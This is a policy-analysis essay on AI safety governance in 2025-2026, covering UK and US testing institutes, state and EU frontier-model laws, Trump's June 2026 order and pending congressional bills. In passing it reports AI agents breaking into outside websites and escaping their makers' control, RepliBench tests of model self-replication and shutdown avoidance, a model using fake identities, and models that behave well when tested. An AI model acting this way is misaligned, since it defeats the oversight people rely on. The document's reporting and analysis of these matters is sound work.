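The evidence from Congress is more mixed. In early September 2026, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described a run of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into outside websites. The Senate was in recess until the middle of the month. Two weeks later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The committee work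 shows that legislators were paying attention, though they had not passed any of these bills. By the end of 2026, presidential candidates were taking up the subject too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, found "clear dividing lines" already forming among the front-runners.

### Money, staff and access to models

UK AISI did not shrink when it was renamed. The government gave the taskforce that preceded it an initial £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which made it the largest body of its kind.

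It also continued to study loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without permission. To do that, a model would have to get hold of its own weights, acquire money and computing power, install itself on new machines and avoid being shut down. The researchers divided these steps into 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the families, the best model succeeded at more than half the tasks at least once in ten tries. The researchers concluded that no model could yet credibly replicate itself in the real world, because models still failed at some necessary steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

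That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In December 2025 it reported that it had tested more than 30 models since its founding, and that the best success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The tests used simplified environments, so the 60 percent figure does not estimate the chance that a model would escape. Still, the British government was repeatedly measuring a speculative danger and publishing results that were awkward for its own policy, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring the danger. The work continued in 2026, when, as Irwin noted, the institute described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities".

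CAISI had a much smaller budget. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the American institute, and that Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it. The maximum had stayed the same for two years while the models became far more capable. Britain, with about a fifth of the population, was spending eight or nine times as much. This comparison somewhat understates the American effort, because NIST, the agency around CAISI, received another $55 million for AI research and measurement. But even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to Trump, said that CAISI lacked "appropriate funding".

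Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that companies had not yet released. That number is hard to interpret because an evaluation can be a brief check for one skill or weeks of expert attack. Several evaluations can also concern the same model, so the total isn't comparable to the 30 models that UK AISI had tested. CAISI also depended on companies' cooperation, because it worked through voluntary agreements, which it widened in 2026. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies machine learning security, told Goldman he was concerned "that the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house".

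Goldman also observed that officials justified the renewed testing much more by immediate threats to national security than by existential danger. American capacity therefore survived the turn away from AI safety policy, with flat funding, and officials focused it mainly on hacking and weapons.

### Who could make companies do anything

The US federal government had little binding power over AI, and it lost that power in January 2025 when the duty to report large training runs ended. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would also have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senators softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

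Senators had many reasons for their vote. Some wanted to protect children online, or musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and others disliked Washington overruling states on anything. Voters seem to have agreed with them. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, surveyed between 1,000 and 2,000 voters in each of June, September and November 2025 and found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption. The vote matters here mainly because it left states free to regulate AI, and three large states went on to write laws for frontier models.

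California came first, when Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so a duty concerning loss of control became state law less than nine months after Trump revoked the federal order. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

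New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, described all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so fast.

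These laws are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by California's main duties, and California officials cannot use the law to block a release. But the laws go further than the federal scheme did, because companies must publish their safety plans and can be fined for breaking them.

Trump tried to stop the states by other means. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from the states on that list. The order could not itself override state laws, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and the order did not deter Illinois either. A bipartisan House draft in June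 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three serious federal bills on frontier AI would preempt stronger state laws.

The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and requires companies to document them. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, the company must normally also test it, reduce any "systemic risk" and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of those risks. The law gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever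 is higher.

Britain had a testing institute but no law requiring AI companies to cooperate with it, so its testers depended on the companies' goodwill as much as American testers did. The Labour government came to office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### Did regulation soften everywhere?

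The best academic evidence on the other side is Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*. They read US, EU and Chinese policy papers, proposals and official statements from 2020 to early 2025 to see how each government defined the problem it was trying to solve. The US government worried about an innovation gap, the EU about a lack of trust and the Chinese government about stability. Mark and Morison found that, despite these differences, all three moved toward "regulatory softening" after 2024, putting innovation ahead of precaution.

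They link the change to investment and technical progress. The alarm of 2023 came soon after global private investment in AI fell by 26 percent in a year, and the softening came after investment reached a record of more than $252 billion in 2024. They also quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, saying in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. If that was the general view in Brussels, European officials were softening their rules even though they expected this advance soon.

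Mark and Morison studied a narrower subject than their conclusion may suggest. They looked at software that makes or informs public-sector decisions, such as who gets a visa or whose tax return an inspector checks. Rules for that kind of software did soften. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, by up to 16 months, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026. Over the same months, rules for frontier models tightened. Mark and Morison's documents stop before California had its law or the European duties applied, so they could hardly have caught this. They also chose documents for their prominence, which suits a study of how governments talk but cannot show how much regulation there was.

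| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention:** US adults who think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| **Capacity:** UK AISI | £100 million to start | About £66 million a year; more than 30 models tested since 2023 | Still publishing tests of frontier models |
| **Capacity:** CAISI | Founded | Renamed; mission narrowed | Up to $10 million, the same ceiling as in 2024; more than 40 evaluations by May |
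| **Binding power:** US federal | Order to report large training runs | Revoked in January | No statute by December |
| **Binding power:** US states | No frontier-model law | California and New York sign laws | Illinois adds a third |
| **Binding power:** EU | Political agreement on the AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Fines possible from August |

Attention faded longest and most clearly in US federal law, where Congress had not replaced the reporting duty nearly two years after the revocation. Catastrophic risk also stopped being the central topic of the international summits in February 2025, and did not regain that place in New Delhi. Among the American public, concern dipped for about two years in one good polling series and recovered in 2026, while in others it never dipped. British capacity did not fade. In the US, funding stayed flat but the work narrowed, so the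 turn left American study of loss of control more neglected than American testing in general.

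## What the US return to model testing in 2026 shows

American testers had kept working on hacking after 2025, and concern about hacking brought the White House back to testing frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws.

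Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that a "remarkable shift" in Washington began with that announcement. For months before, the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws.

### From Mythos to the December deadlines

In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Goldman reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on 6 May that the administration was considering an executive order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A month later Sacks used the same comparison as a warning.

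A draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing in May, saying the order could hurt American competitiveness. Sacks, by then outside the White House, negotiated a 30-day window and a voluntary scheme while others pushed for a mandatory one, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Axios described the cancelled version as stricter, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main changes were a shorter window, which Sacks and his allies had cut by 60 days, and a consulting role for the Commerce Department.

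That role mattered little, because Commerce had stronger powers through export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos but with added safeguards. Three days later Commerce's export-control arm ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Another company had apparently told officials about a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

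Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. CBS News reported in September that they had finalised it in August but had not published it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

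By September, the news was about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and on 29 September he signed a nonbinding accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

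### How the June order differs from Biden's

Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) called the June order a fundamental shift, while Axios wrote that it let the White House "kick the can down the road". Both descriptions are fair, because the order reversed the administration's attitude to testing but required less of companies than the earlier order Trump had revoked.

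| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Nobody; developers of models with advanced hacking ability may take part |
| **What the government gets** | Training plans, security measures, results of the company's own red-team tests | Access to the model itself |
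| **When** | During development; every quarter under a rule that Commerce never finished | Up to 30 days before the first release to other trusted partners |
| **Penalty** | None in the order, though the Defense Production Act punishes wilful refusal | None |

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows that the new scheme is narrow. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help somebody design a pathogen, or that tended to evade its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. The order also includes language, which Sacks had sought, that rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement.

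In one respect, though, the June order goes further than Biden's. Testers who have the model can look for problems that the company did not look for and so could not include in a report. But thirty days is a short time for this work, and nothing in the order prevents a release if the testers have not finished by then or disagree with the company about a flaw.

### Who noticed the danger

More than sixteen months passed between the revocation and the June order without an AI catastrophe, so in the plainest sense the government reacted in time. Anthropic deserves much of the credit. If a less cautious company had reached the same ability first and put its model on sale, officials would have started work on the order after attackers had the model.

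Government testers at CAISI had kept evaluating models in the meantime, and may well have seen hacking ability rising. But Goldman, Bullock and the Brennan Center all trace the White House's shift to Mythos, and Hassett named that model as the reason for the order. Nothing CAISI found before April had produced a comparable response.

Companies continued to supply the warnings. A company apparently prompted the export controls in June. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that learns of dangers this way depends on companies' motives for reporting them. A developer that announces a frightening ability is also advertising a powerful product, and a company that reports a loophole in another company's model may have commercial reasons for doing so. These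 motives don't make the warnings false, but a company with a strong reason to keep quiet might not have given a warning.

Officials could reasonably have been surprised by the date, since Epoch AI estimates that anyone following the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around November 2026. They had much less excuse for being surprised by the danger, because Lutnick had put cybersecurity on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks in June 2025. The administration had assigned a small team to the problem but left the rest of the preparation until a company forced it to act.

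### Would the old rule have caught Mythos?

If Trump had kept Biden's reporting duty with its threshold unchanged, it would have missed most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The duty applied only above 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

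Mythos may be an exception. Its training compute does not appear to be public, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so Mythos and Fable could have used more. For illustration, Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations. If Mythos took the same, it used three times the training threshold. A cluster at the old order's reporting limit of 10^20 operations a second would need about 35 days to train it at full capacity, or 87 days at a more realistic 40 percent. Under the quarterly reporting rule that Commerce had proposed, officials would probably have known about the training run before it began, and would later have received the company's own test results on software exploits. They could not have stopped the release, and Anthropic disclosed the danger anyway, so the benefit would have been some months' notice.

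If Mythos had instead taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, Anthropic would have owed no report on it, though the model would have been just as good at hacking. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Nesov estimated that methods new in 2026 cut it to about a third. A company using them could match the hypothetical 3 × 10^26 model with 10^26 operations and owe no report, because the old rule required one only above 10^26.

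Commerce could have lowered the threshold, which was a stopgap under Biden's order. At 10^25, the European Union's figure, the rule would have covered Mythos in both cases, but also many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would pass the European line by the end of 2028, though they did so well before Kaplan disclosed how little computing power some leading models needed. Epoch AI concluded in its projections of model counts that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would have kept the list short but missed more of the efficient models.

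Officials also probably would not have known to lower the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high, so an official relying on them would have expected Anthropic to file. When no report arrived, the official could at least have telephoned to ask why. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, had recommended using computing power in roughly this way, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, to be updated and combined with other measures.

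The old rule would therefore have given useful warning of Mythos if the model was large, or if Commerce had kept revising the rule. A threshold based on ability, like the one in the June order, works better because it can cover capable models trained with little compute. But Trump made that threshold voluntary and limited it to hacking. California's law still relies on a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

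### Was the government up to the job?

CAISI lost two directors in about three months. In April the administration dismissed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after a few days in the post. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST then also became the centre's acting director.

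In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is believable after the Burns affair. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

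Outsiders have little evidence with which to settle that disagreement. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders would not be able to tell if the White House softened a finding.

The agencies that share the work had their own problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three that Trump put in charge of the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Brennan Center also doubted that the Treasury, which knows banking security well, had the expertise to lead a broader response to AI risks.

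The accusation of political targeting is more serious. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

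Allies of the administration denied the alleged motive, and some evidence supports them. Commerce let the models return after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare reported in October, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The motive remains unproven, but the June action came before the classified tests existed, and officials gave only vague security reasons for it. If the government had published its standard, it could have shown that it would treat any company the same way.

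The administration's defenders can reply, with good reason, that an informal system moves faster than Congress can. Trump signed the June order within about two months of the Mythos announcement, whereas the Biden administration had not finished its reporting rule after nearly fifteen months. The AI bills that Saxena counted were still waiting for the House floor in mid-September. The NSA can also change its threshold without a new regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that, because only about five companies build frontier models, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. It added that a testing requirement can be enforced only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

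However, the speed came partly from compulsion. The year's quickest and most forceful step was an export-control order that Anthropic had to obey. Afterwards, Thierer thought the vetting of new models was "not voluntary at all", and Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. Companies can legally decline a test, but they now know what may happen if they do. The government therefore has considerable leverage, and companies have few of the protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

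### Does a response to hacking say anything about loss of control?

Hacking is an unusually easy danger for governments to recognise, and they already have agencies that deal with it. Tests of a model's hacking ability also provide some evidence about loss of control, because a model trying to escape its operators would probably have to break into other systems. These tests can help show whether a model could escape, but they cannot show whether it would try.

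The events of September are better evidence. Officials responded to loss of control once AI agents had visibly escaped their makers, and the December commitments address it fairly directly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' controls are to monitor "the alignment of models" so that models do not enter digital systems "in unexpected ways". Nobody in the administration was asking companies for that in early 2025.

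But the government responded much less forcefully to loss of control than to hacking. It arranged to examine models itself for hacking and took two off the market, but for loss of control it asked companies to examine themselves, and by early November it had not said how it would check that they did. The danger it responded to was also conspicuous, since an agent turns up on somebody else's website and the owner complains. Bengio and colleagues had worried about systems that behave well when they detect a test. Such a model would leave no incident to react to, and an auditor looking for unexpected access might find nothing wrong. The events of 2026 are decent evidence that Washington reacts to failures it can see, but almost no evidence about whether it would react to hidden ones.

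### What Congress might make binding

Congress has been trying to replace the informal system with a statute. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on those subjects, the Foundation for American Innovation noted. Trahan's revised version drops that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

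In early December, Hashim and colleagues compared three proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the loosest because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the administration's present practice into law. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

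The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal standards before a company could use them, even internally. This matters for loss of control because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals.

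None of these proposals can bind anyone soon. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. If the next Congress enacted SAFE at once, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028 at the earliest.
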